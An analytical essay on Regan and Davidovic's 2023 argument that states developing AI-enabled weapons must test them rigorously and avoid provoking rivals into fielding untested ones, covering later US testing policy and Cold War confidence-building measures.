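# Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic's "Just Preparation for War and AI-Enabled Weapons"

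## The article and the idea of just preparation for war

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), by Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic, is a six-page article on the ethics of building weapons that use artificial intelligence. It belongs to the just war tradition, the centuries-old body of thought on when war is morally permissible and how soldiers may fight it. Regan and Davidovic focus on the period before any war, when a state is designing and buying its weapons. They argue that a state developing AI-enabled weapons has a duty to test them rigorously before deploying them, and a duty to develop them without frightening other states into deploying untested ones.

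Regan is a law professor at Georgetown University, where he co-directs a center on national security law. Davidovic is a philosopher at the University of Iowa and chief ethics officer of BABL AI, an AI auditing firm. Both are fellows of the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership at the US Naval Academy.

*Frontiers in Big Data* published the article on 12 May 2023 as a "Conceptual Analysis". It contains no experiment, dataset or worked case of a weapon that failed, so the reader has to judge it on its reasoning and the policy literature behind it. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Helkala, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes the article as part of a collection that began as a project at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, though the journal published it separately.

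Davidovic and Regan have since expanded the article twice. *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, a report published by BABL AI and the Stockdale Center in October 2023, extends the argument from six pages to more than forty. *Jus Ante Bellum and AI-enabled Weapons* (2025) restates it as a chapter in a volume on just war theory and AI. All three versions set out the same two duties, but the authors become less firm with each version about whether a state may build these weapons in the first place.

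### From just war to just preparation

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), most work on the ethics of war separates two sets of principles. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may resort to war. For instance, the state must have a just cause and must have run out of milder options. *Jus in bello* governs how a state may fight. Its forces may not target civilians, mistreat prisoners or use inhumane methods.

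*Jus ante bellum*, just preparation for war, is a much newer label. Several writers came up with it independently in the 2000s, according to the philosopher Roger Wertheimer's *Jus Ante Bellum* (2015), and they meant quite different things by it, from religious peacemaking to embargoes to the moral education of officers. The version Regan and Davidovic take up comes from the philosopher Harry van der Linden's *Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)* (2010), a paper he gave at Michigan State University. Van der Linden asked how a state should prepare for possible conflicts so that it begins, fights and ends its wars only justly. He proposed six principles and concluded that the United States satisfied none of them. One principle ties a country's basic defence structure to a single just cause, protecting people against massive human rights violations by armed force. Another requires the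 country to weigh security against goods such as education and health. He was criticizing American military supremacy, as he did in *From Hiroshima to Baghdad* (2010).

Regan and Davidovic keep van der Linden's question but not his six principles. They also drop the part about ending wars, and ask only about unjust resort to force and unjust use of it. Their version is much less demanding than his, and a defence ministry could apply it to itself without first questioning its own size.

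In his book *Ethics, Security, and the War Machine* (2020), Ned Dobos raised the prior question of whether a state may create and maintain the means to wage war at all. Regan and Davidovic answer it in one sentence, agreeing with Cécile Fabre and adding no defence of their own. Fabre argued in 2021 that a state may keep an army ready for war because the army enables it to protect people from violent infringements of their fundamental rights. Some pacifists think that civilian-based defence could replace regular armed forces against an invader, a view debated in the same 2021 issue of *Ethics & International Affairs* as Fabre's essay. A reader who shares that view has no reason to follow Regan and Davidovic's argument further.

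### The argument, step by step

Regan and Davidovic write in continuous prose, but one can break their reasoning into numbered steps:

1. A state may develop AI-enabled weapons to protect its population, given that several other states are exploring them.
2. A state must prepare for war in ways that minimise the risk of unjust resort to force and of unjust fighting.
3. AI-enabled weapons tend to be brittle and opaque, and a state that deploys them too early raises both risks.
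4. A state that feels threatened by another's AI-enabled weapons may rush its own into service without proper checks.
5. So, from steps 2 and 3, a state must put such a weapon through rigorous testing and legal review before deploying it.
6. And, from steps 2 and 4, it must develop such weapons in ways that minimise the chance of setting off a rush.

Engineers call the testing in step 5 TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), which checks that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. The fear in step 4 is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's military investment makes others feel less safe and prompts them to arm. Regan and Davidovic also want states to think carefully about which tasks to give to machines and which to humans. This looks like a third requirement in the article's introduction, but in the October report they make it part of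 the duty to test.

Taken literally, the word "minimise" in step 2 would cancel step 1, because a state that builds no AI-enabled weapons runs no risk of misusing them. Regan and Davidovic must mean, roughly, that a state should make the risks as small as it can while still defending its people. They do not explain how much risk a state may accept for a given gain in defence. In the October report, they concede that no formula exists for one such trade-off, how open a state should be about its own systems.

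### Which weapons count

Regan and Davidovic define an AI-enabled weapon as one that uses AI and machine-learning models in the targeting process. The definition includes software that only recognises objects or advises a commander, so it covers far more than the autonomous weapons discussed in public debate, which select and attack targets by themselves.

Regan and Davidovic don't limit their definition to autonomous weapons because targeting takes several steps, and machines can shape a person's understanding of the situation well before that person decides whether to fire. Suppose a system marks a truck as a missile launcher and ranks it first among the available targets. An officer then orders the strike, so nobody would call the weapon autonomous. If the truck turns out to be carrying grain, the error still began in the software. A definition limited to autonomous weapons would not cover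 this system, and it would let a state escape both duties by having a person give the final order to fire.

The definition is harder to defend in what it excludes. In a footnote, Regan and Davidovic leave out a self-driving tank, on the ground that it raises very different issues from AI used for fighting. The October report's broader wording covers any weapon that relies on machine-learning algorithms to function, so it would seem to include the tank, and probably should. If a tank runs over civilians because its navigation fails in snow, a brittle AI system has harmed innocent people, which is what Regan and Davidovic are worried about.

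### How brittle and opaque weapons could lead to injustice

A brittle system tends to fail outside the circumstances for which its makers built or trained it. Davidovic and Regan point out that an object-recognition model may work very well in one climate or region and badly in another, for reasons nobody anticipated. Operators may not notice when the system is outside those circumstances, and may be unable to predict what it will do there. An opaque system's operator cannot understand why it produces its outputs. Each problem makes the other worse, because an operator who cannot see why the system flagged a target has very little basis for doubting it.

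In a crisis where two states have forces close together and nobody has fired, such a system could mistake a routine manoeuvre for preparation for an attack, and respond or advise a response. An experienced officer might guess that the other side was only posturing, but the system lacks an officer's sense of what people are likely to intend. Regan and Davidovic take this worry from a 2021 report on AI and international stability by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre.

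Escalation can also happen when a system works as designed, if the adversary cannot tell whether a human intended its action and assumes hostile intent as a precaution. This route has little to do with brittleness, or with opacity as Regan and Davidovic define it, because the adversary is the one who is uncertain, not the operator. The owner could test the weapon for years without removing that uncertainty. In the October report, Davidovic and Regan add the possibility of a "flash war", in which autonomous systems on both sides react to one another in ways nobody planned, like the trading algorithms behind sudden crashes in financial markets. In all these scenarios, a state could end up resorting to war without a just cause.

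In battle, the most direct danger is that a poorly tested system harms innocent people. Regan and Davidovic also fear that the small mistakes that happen in every war could grow into catastrophes before humans have time to step in, especially if opposing systems trade attacks and counterattacks at machine speed.

Regan and Davidovic move rather quickly here from harm to wrongdoing. The passage they quote from Horowitz and Scharre lists accidents, including fratricide, the killing of one's own side's troops. Fratricide does not breach jus in bello if Wertheimer is right that its rules forbid only harms to the enemy. On his view, even a commander who tortures his own subordinates, however monstrous, does not violate them. Nor does every civilian death break the rules. On the usual understanding, they forbid attacks on civilians and careless or excessive harm to them, so a genuine accident need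 not be a breach. But a state that knows these weapons fail unpredictably, and fields one without testing it, has not taken the care that the rules demand. Once that premise is added, it is a short step to a duty to test.

The evidence for step 3 consists of scenarios. Regan and Davidovic's claim that systems "at this point" tend to be brittle refers to the technology of 2023. Better performance in unfamiliar conditions would weaken the first route to escalation but not affect the second.

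### Whether these are principles of just war

Eight years before the article appeared, Wertheimer complained that writers on jus ante bellum start with prescriptions they want to promote and then present them as just war principles, hoping to gain some of the prestige of jus ad bellum and jus in bello. He proposed that a rule belongs in just war theory only if one can reasonably hope that all or most states will eventually commit to it and accept sanctions for breaking it. That hope is reasonable only where states gain from each other's compliance.

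Van der Linden's principles do badly on this test. No world court could decide whether a country has struck the right balance between security and schools, and Wertheimer thinks the country's own politics should settle that question. A general rule against endangering peace does no better. Making a poor nation richer can endanger peace by giving it the means to fight, and whether an act endangers peace depends on how other states react.

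The duty to test weapons seems fairly workable, since every state gains if its rivals' weapons do not misfire. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already covers part of it by requiring states to review whether a new weapon can be used in compliance with international law. The duty not to alarm other states looks much more like the rule against endangering peace. Davidovic and Regan ultimately ask states to try in good faith to balance reassurance against defence, and it is hard to imagine a tribunal judging whether they had done so.

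Wertheimer himself treats failing the test as a good but not conclusive reason to deny that a duty is a principle of just war, and he grants that a rule can be important without being one. Regan and Davidovic can also answer the point about prestige, because their duties follow from the two older sets of principles. If it is wrong to kill civilians through carelessness, it is already wrong, in peacetime, to field a weapon likely to do so. They could drop the term *jus ante bellum* and lose very little except some claim to novelty, because the idea would then be mostly a reminder that the old duties start earlier than people think.

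David Rodin objects to the word *ante*. His essay "Justice Between Wars" appeared in the same issue of Ethics & International Affairs as Fabre's, and the legal scholar Asaf Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, cites it as a case for replacing jus ante bellum with *jus inter bellum*, justice between wars. Rodin includes weapons design and procurement in that period, so he shares a subject with Regan and Davidovic. The change of term could still matter, because in Step 2 they judge preparation only by the wars it might lead to. Someone using a theory of justice between wars could also weigh the effects of preparation on a society when no war ever comes, such as the money spent or the military's influence on civilian life. Regan and Davidovic could adopt Rodin's term and keep both duties, but they would have more to weigh before calling a weapons programme just.

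### The case for a ban

People who want to prohibit these weapons reject step 1, and Fabre's defence of standing armies does not rebut their objection. A state may be permitted to keep an army without being permitted to use every kind of weapon; states with armies have outlawed chemical weapons. Regan and Davidovic themselves hold that a state must justify the particular ways it prepares for war. Their one-sentence justification for AI-enabled weapons is that several states are paying attention to the technology and a state needs to protect its population.

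Van der Linden used the same framework to reach the opposite conclusion from Regan and Davidovic. His 2015 chapter, *Drone Warfare and Just War Theory*, applied just military preparedness to drones and concluded that morality demands an international ban on weaponised drones and that states should certainly adopt a treaty against autonomous lethal weapons. Part of his reasoning, given in *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (2016), is that drones let a government kill at almost no risk to its own soldiers, so the public notices less and asks fewer questions. His main example is the CIA's largely secret campaign in Pakistan. At its peak in 2010, 128 confirmed strikes killed between 755 and 1,108 people, including 89 to 197 civilians. He also thinks the absence of ground troops helps explain why President Obama announced the intervention in Libya without seeking authorisation from Congress.

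If van der Linden is right, a weapon can make unjust war more likely by working well. Testing does not solve this problem, because a more reliable weapon makes force more tempting. Davidovic and Regan nearly make this point in the October report, where they grant that lower risk to a state's own troops could make a pre-emptive strike more appealing, but they treat it as another feature of the security dilemma. Van der Linden's evidence concerns aircraft flown remotely by human pilots thousands of miles away, so it applies to AI only by analogy, though the analogy seems fair.

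Regan and Davidovic define AI-enabled weapons broadly enough that their argument would still matter if a treaty banned autonomous lethal weapons. Such a treaty would not cover most target-recognition and advisory software, and states would still need rules for developing it. Regan and Davidovic are also open to limits, and suggest that states could close some geographic areas to autonomous systems and pledge to keep AI out of nuclear weapon systems. A ban also requires agreement among states. Until they reach one, each government has to decide how to act, and the two duties apply to that decision.

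Regan and Davidovic have moved toward this position over time. In the May 2023 article, they write that a state "is justified" in investing in AI-enabled weapons, but by October they write that it "may be justified". They add that a rival's programme does not necessarily call for a matching one, and that AI might help to reduce civilian casualties. In the 2025 chapter, they set aside calls for prohibition or restriction and address the states that carry on regardless. This is the easiest version to defend, since even someone who wants a total ban can agree that a state which builds the weapons anyway must test them. But it does not help a government decide whether to build them, and fulfilling both duties would not prove that a government was right to start.

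## The duty to test before deployment

Before a state fields an AI-enabled weapon it has decided to build, it must put the weapon through legal review and through testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), a process from systems engineering. Regan and Davidovic note that the terminology varies and the steps overlap, but each step has a different purpose. Testing means running the system and recording what it does. Evaluation means judging whether those results are good enough for the mission. Verification means checking that the system meets the specification its future user wrote, and validation means checking that this specification serves the user's goals.

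Suppose an army orders software that finds missile launchers in aerial photographs, and the specification requires it to find 95% of them. In trials it finds 97%, so it passes verification. But the specification sets no limit on how often the software may mistake a grain truck for a launcher, and it does so constantly. The army wanted to destroy launchers and spare everything else, so the software fails validation. More trials against the same specification would not help, because the specification is at fault.

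### Trust in a weapon

Regan and Davidovic want TEVV to give commanders and operators the right amount and kind of trust in a weapon. The amount is right, or calibrated, when people rely on a system only as far as its performance in that context justifies. An operator with calibrated trust might accept the software's labels on a clear day but check each one in fog.

Regan and Davidovic draw on Roff and Danks's *Trust but Verify* (2018) to distinguish predictability-based trust from values-based trust. Predictability-based trust is enough for a rifle, which a soldier trusts because it fires when she pulls the trigger. She has values-based trust in a comrade, whom she can rely on in situations they never trained for because she knows what he believes and cares about. Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon calls for values-based trust, because nobody can predict its behaviour well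 enough in the changing conditions of war. They also think that current procurement and training give soldiers no way to develop such trust. They suggest giving the weapon a specialist handler, as with a military animal, or training it together with its whole unit, in the slides of a talk titled *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*.

Regan and Davidovic hope that testing can provide some of the missing trust. If testers check a weapon against ethical as well as technical requirements, its operators can expect it to behave predictably and in accordance with jus in bello. This would be valuable, but the trust would still be based on prediction. Roff and Danks want values-based trust for situations where a weapon's behavior can't be reliably predicted, and past tests are a poor guide to those situations. The lack of values-based trust matters less for advisory software because a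 person with her own values still decides whether to fire, although the software influences her.

### Why testing is hard

Testers can try any weapon in only a fraction of the conditions it might face. AI-enabled weapons are harder to test thoroughly because they perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings and may respond differently to the same situation each time. Regan and Davidovic call the range of scenarios to test "immense, if not infinite". The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which checks whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions, acknowledges in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" for any weapon.

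Failures of AI-enabled weapons are also harder to predict and understand than those of conventional weapons. An engineer who finds a cracked firing pin knows roughly which other rifles to inspect, but when a neural network misreads one photograph, the engineer may have little idea which others it will misread.

Private companies develop much of the AI, often as components for a larger weapon, so testers may struggle to assemble data that tests every component. In their October 2023 report, Davidovic and Regan add that it can be unclear what to test. One object-recognition algorithm might help to steer a tank and pick out targets, and its output might feed another algorithm that advises a commander. The combined system could fail even if each algorithm passed its own test.

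The following calculation, which is not from the article, illustrates how much testing may be needed. Suppose a weapon completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. Testers would therefore need about 300 trials without a failure to bound the rate near 1%, and about 30,000 to bound it near 1 in 10,000.

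The bound also holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. If they want the same 1% bound for each combination of ten kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather, and day or night, they need 300 trials without a failure in each of the 100 combinations, unless they have good reason to think that performance in one carries over to another. The trials must also be independent, so 300 photographs from one flight over one valley are closer to one trial than to 300.

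### Adapting the tests

Regan and Davidovic propose five changes to conventional TEVV:

- Testing should continue throughout the weapon's life, and testers should repeat parts of it when the weapon enters a new environment.
- Where the risks are especially high, testers should prefer data from actual conditions to data from simulations.
- Forces should deploy the weapon gradually, much as a hospital lets a junior doctor take on riskier work without supervision over time.
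- Testers should compare the weapon with a human or some other non-AI alternative for the same task.
- What testers learn should shape how the military trains and certifies operators, so they need to test the weapon with real users as well as testing the algorithm alone.

An example shows what the October report adds. An army tests object-recognition software in a desert, where it completes 300 trials without a failure, and then sends it to a snowy forest. In the desert, the model may have learned to pick out vehicles partly by their dark shadows on the sand. In the forest, snow blurs the vehicles' outlines and trees cast shadows everywhere. The software begins to miss launchers and label woodpiles as trucks, while its display looks the same as before. The operator may still believe the 1% figure, even though it comes from trials that included no snow.

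Davidovic and Regan would have testers define an operating envelope, the set of conditions under which they expect the system to perform as intended. Here the envelope would include only deserts, so the commander would know not to rely on the software in the forest. Under their "modular" approach to retesting, testers would have to test image recognition again after a change of climate, but would not have to repeat every test of the rest of the weapon. The army could also try shadow testing, in which the software records what it would have done but cannot act on it. Human analysts would still choose the targets, and testers could compare their choices with the software's.

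A state must test a system before deployment, but most data from actual conditions comes from deployment. Shadow testing and gradual fielding ease this tension by letting a force collect that data while mistakes still do little harm. Neither will reveal every problem, though, since an enemy has no reason to adapt to a system that never acts.

### How much testing is enough

Regan and Davidovic give no maximum failure rate and no method for setting one. Drawing on a 2021 presentation by Jane Pinelis about testing AI-enabled weapons, they suggest that militaries may have to stop insisting on precise risk figures and accept some risk of failure. Designers would then concentrate on making systems fail "gracefully", without causing harm or endangering the wider operation. No weapon is perfectly safe, so militaries do have to accept some risk. But some failures cannot be graceful, such as when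 software misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher and an officer fires on it.

There probably can't be a single reliability threshold for all weapons. The article *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a reliability score means little unless it specifies a task, an environment and a user. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will keep it working better than a novice would. This variation is a reason to set many thresholds rather than none. Defining an operating envelope requires thresholds anyway, because someone has to decide how well the system must perform in snow before the envelope can include snow.

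The article comes closest to setting a standard in its comparison of weapons with their alternatives. This comparison suggests that a state should not field a weapon that performs worse than the people or simpler machines it would replace. But testers need to measure failure rates fairly well to make the comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the article's advice to move away from precise figures. A weapon could also outperform a poor alternative and still kill far too many civilians.

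As the duty stands, a government eager to field a weapon can call almost any test programme rigorous. Regan and Davidovic could strengthen the duty by requiring the state to set acceptable failure rates before testing begins and to let testers independent of the weapon's developers judge the results.

### Legal review

The article's abstract makes legal review part of the duty to test, but Regan and Davidovic barely develop the idea in the body. In a legal review, lawyers check whether a new weapon complies with international law, including whether forces can direct it at a specific military target. Traditionally, engineers test the weapon first, and lawyers then use the results as evidence.

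In the October report, Davidovic and Regan take up a suggestion by the legal scholars Vestner and Rossi that testing and legal review should run side by side, with legal requirements written into the technical specification. In the earlier launcher example, a lawyer might have insisted on a limit on how often the software could mislabel civilian trucks, and verification would then have caught the fault. Davidovic and Regan add that a change in circumstances that requires new tests may also require a new legal review.

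A weapon can pass review and still contribute to unlawful attacks, depending on how forces use it. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) discuss Lavender and Gospel, systems that the Israeli military has used to generate targets in Gaza. They think both could in principle pass a formal review, and that the problem is more how the military uses them, at great speed and scale. They also describe how operators repurposed Project Maven, which began as a video analysis tool, for targeting. Under Regan and Davidovic's approach, a change like that should lead to new tests and probably a new review, but only if someone notices that the tool's purpose has changed.

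### Are AI systems still brittle?

Testers still cannot rule out the brittleness that Regan and Davidovic attributed to AI systems in 2023, although the technology has improved greatly since then. The Department of Defense's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes comprehensive testing as challenging for many AI components and the methods for assessing them as still emerging. Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield. They also cite reporting from Gaza that target-generating software contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because the software had limited technical accuracy.

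A system can make mistakes even in the conditions it was built for, so inaccuracy is different from brittleness. This evidence is a reason for caution about test results, although none of it measures how often a weapon fails when conditions change. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its operational performance, so a high score on a fixed set of photographs is weak evidence that a weapon is ready for a battlefield.

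### US testing in 2025 and 2026

In its written policy, the United States has adopted much of what Regan and Davidovic recommend. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It requires testing to continue after a system enters service and to cover the AI model and its human operators together. Testers must also keep an independent dataset that the developers never see, with examples unlike the training data, which directly test for brittleness. However, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning because the department considered its test procedures for them immature.

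The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), dated February, later provided guidance on testing during development. The Department of Defense (2025) also completed a guidebook on autonomous systems in September.

Between the two guidebooks, the department shrank the office that oversees operational testing (DOT&E). In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut DOT&E from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 45 positions in January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also records that the number of weapons programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell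 from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

Some of those programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cuts do not explain the whole fall. But DOT&E staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO identified this risk but did not confirm a case of it happening. Its figures cover all kinds of weapons and do not show how many of the programmes involve AI.

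Other details bear more directly on AI. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished DOT&E's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Its head had co-sponsored research on how to test AI, published in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). Under the 2024 manual, DOT&E approves exceptions to the testing procedures for systems on its oversight list, so a shorter list probably means that more systems can depart from the procedures without its approval.

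In a November 2025 speech quoted by Defense News, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Regan and Davidovic's framework leaves some room for this argument, since a state that delays a good weapon leaves its people less well protected. But an undiscovered fault is also an operational risk, and with an AI-enabled weapon, civilians may bear much of it.

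The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in the same spirit on 9 January 2026. The strategy aims to shorten development, remove internal approval barriers and deploy AI agents for battle management, according to DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy*. If those agents rely on generative AI, as seems likely, they fall into the gap that the 2024 manual left.

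The strategy still includes testing. AFACPO's summary, *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026), lists continuous test and evaluation alongside rapid model updates. Regan and Davidovic also ask for continuous testing. But each substantial update makes earlier trials a less reliable guide, so testers have to work as fast as developers. The Pentagon has few people for related work. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

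The rules may soon change. In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E promised to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals, and GAO records a plan to revise the department's policies on weapons testing by the end of the year. Outsiders will have trouble judging how well the new system works. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Warren and other critics of the cuts said that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, and asked Hegseth to restore them.

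## The duty not to push other states into haste

A state can test its own weapons thoroughly and still cause another state to field untested ones. Regan and Davidovic think governments ordinarily have good reason to test their weapons, if only to keep control of them, but that fear of a rival could override that reason. The second duty they describe therefore concerns how other states perceive a weapons programme.

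### Jervis's two conditions

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how states that want only to be safe can end up threatening each other. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. But Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

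Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends largely on two conditions. The first is whether offence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If so, a state cannot wait for clear evidence that a rival is arming, because the war may be over before its own new weapons reach the troops. The second is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A country with only forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them poses little threat, and its neighbours can see that. Jervis thought the dilemma almost disappears when weapons differ this clearly.

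Governments act on their beliefs about these conditions, and those beliefs can be wrong. Before 1914, most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly and with few losses, so they armed fast and felt pressure to strike first. They were proved wrong only after the war had begun, when trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage.

### Why AI could make it worse

Regan and Davidovic give five reasons why AI-enabled weapons may bring about both conditions:

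- Software determines what the weapon can do, so rivals cannot see its capabilities from outside. Two identical drones may leave very different decisions to their human operators.
- AI changes so fast that even an accurate estimate of a rival's capabilities soon goes out of date.
- AI has many uses, and a rival will struggle to find every place where another military has put it.
- States have little shared experience of these weapons on which to base negotiations.
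- Governments may believe that operating at machine speed gives a decisive advantage, and that a victim would be unable to respond.

The first four reasons are about uncertainty. In the October 2023 report, Davidovic and Regan infer from them that states will find it extremely difficult to distinguish offensive AI-enabled weapons from defensive ones. That is plausible for software that could run on almost anything, but too strong for some weapons. A fixed gun that shoots down incoming missiles cannot capture a town, however good its software is. Even so, the distinction is never perfectly clear, because defensive weapons can help an attack succeed. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops.

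Only the point about speed concerns the advantage of offence, and it depends on states believing that speed favours the attacker. Fast machines could help a defender just as much, for instance by intercepting missiles. But the case of 1914 suggests that a mistaken belief would be enough to cause trouble, which is all Regan and Davidovic need for their argument.

A shift towards offence may not always leave states worse off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As offence's advantage grew, the states' welfare first fell and then partly recovered. The model is about arms and war, though, and a state could be better off overall in it and still field weapons too early.

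### A game with two states

A simple game, which is not in the article, shows when reassurance can prevent a rush. Two states each choose whether to test a new weapon fully or rush it into service. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests** | 4 | 1 |
| **State rushes** | 3 | 2 |

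Let p be the chance that the rival tests. On average, testing is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Testing is at least as good as rushing whenever p is one half or more. A state that puts the chance at 40% will rush (2.4 against 2.2), and one that puts it at 60% will test (2.8 against 2.6). Both states most prefer the outcome in which both test, so a credible message that raises each state's estimate from 40% to 60% is enough to get them both to test. Jervis calls a game with these preferences a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who all eat well if they trap a stag together but may each chase a rabbit if they doubt the others.

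If the payoff for rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, rushing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always 1 more than testing. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance fails because a state that fully believes its rival's promise to test will still rush, to get 5 instead of 4. Jervis notes that the states can cooperate if they play the game indefinitely, since each then has a reason to preserve the other's cooperation. But a state can only respond to cheating it can detect, and rivals would have trouble detecting a skipped software test.

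The game that governments are playing depends on what they think an untested weapon would do. If they expect it to misfire and kill their own troops, 3 is a reasonable payoff for rushing alone. If they think a six-month lead could win a war, 5 is more realistic. Regan and Davidovic don't separate these cases, and most of their remedies work only in the first case.

States could also reduce the harm of being the only one to test. If that payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 in the original table, testing becomes the better choice once p reaches one third. A state whose forces and communications could survive a surprise attack can take the time to test even if it trusts its rival less. Regan and Davidovic do not list this kind of resilience among their remedies, which seems like a real omission.

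### The remedies

Regan and Davidovic first argue that a state should not describe its systems as giving it an unprecedented, decisive advantage, and should avoid announcing an "AI arms race". In the game, this kind of talk can make a rival see a 3 as a 5. Davidovic and Regan later also warned against describing war run mostly by machines as inevitable, because a government that believes this will see careful thought about the role of humans as lost time.

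Most of the other remedies are confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through exchanges of information or agreed practices. For example, a state can publicly commit to fielding only weapons that it has tested and reviewed. Regan and Davidovic call this a "costly signal", meaning one that a state would be unlikely to send if it were bluffing. But a bluffing state could easily make such a promise. The October report gives a better explanation based on the testing itself, which costs money and delays deployment, so a state in a hurry would not want to do it.

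Evidence that a state tests its weapons shows that it is careful but not that it is peaceful, since an aggressor also wants weapons that work. This may be an advantage, because proving that one tests is much less dangerous than proving good intentions. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery 2006) argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. On Regan and Davidovic's account, AI-enabled weapons are likely to meet neither condition, so a state that used them to prove its good intentions would put itself in danger.

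A rival has to be able to see that testing is taking place, so states need to exchange information. They could publish how they test without publishing the results, as the United States does with its legal reviews of weapons. They could agree on definitions, so that two militaries discussing the risks of a system mean the same thing. They could also share methods for keeping a system within set limits and shutting it down if it exceeds them. Davidovic and Regan also suggest informal meetings between experts and joint research modelled on the Apollo–Soyuz space mission. They hope that these practices will gradually create common norms under which every state expects the others to test.

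Inspection would come later. Outsiders might watch a weapon operate without seeing its code, but its owner could install different software the day after they left.

States could also limit where they use AI, by keeping it out of nuclear weapon systems or by barring autonomous systems from places such as a demilitarised zone or an airline route. Davidovic and Regan add that states could agree on how autonomous forces should behave when they meet.

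### Lessons from the Cold War

That last proposal copies the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Davidovic and Regan also cite the hotline set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and advance notice of large military exercises. Their other example, Open Skies, is a poor fit because they present it as an American–Soviet agreement, and the treaty dates from 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

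Regan and Davidovic themselves have doubts about the comparison with the Cold War. Both sides in the Cold War knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what they needed to avoid, but in 2023 nobody had a comparable understanding of AI-enabled weapons. Surveillance could reveal most Cold War weapons but cannot reveal software. It may also be hard to establish whether an AI system caused harm by accident or on purpose. Private companies develop much of the technology, whereas states controlled nuclear weapons centrally. Regan and Davidovic also cite Marie-France Desjardins's finding that confidence-building measures typically suffer from unclear obligations, vague wording and a lack of verification.

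Against this, they cite Matthijs Maas's argument that advanced military AI requires so much computing power and expertise that only a few leading states would need to agree, much as with nuclear weapons. Some of their examples would carry over to AI better than others. The missile treaty limited what states could build, so each side had to be able to check what the other had built. A hotline works even if neither side knows what is inside the other's weapons, and rules for encounters at sea govern conduct that both crews can observe. Measures like the hotline and the rules at sea look like the more promising place to start.

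### Objections to the duty

Regan and Davidovic do not discuss one objection to this duty: if one state's programme frightens another into fielding an untested weapon, it seems odd to blame the first state for the second's choice. But they could answer it fairly well. A host who keeps pouring drinks for a guest who is about to drive does something wrong, and the guest is no less responsible for the crash. Similarly, the second state breaches its own duty to test, and the first may have breached a duty not to encourage this.

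Regan and Davidovic say in the introduction that development must not "trigger" a security dilemma, but in the abstract they say that a state must "minimize the likelihood" of one. Under the first wording, a paranoid or cynical rival could make any programme wrongful by reacting badly to it. The second is more defensible, because a state then answers for its own conduct and for the reactions it could reasonably have foreseen. Even so, a state cannot rely only on its own sense of being harmless, because, as Jervis observed, states tend to underestimate how much they menace others.

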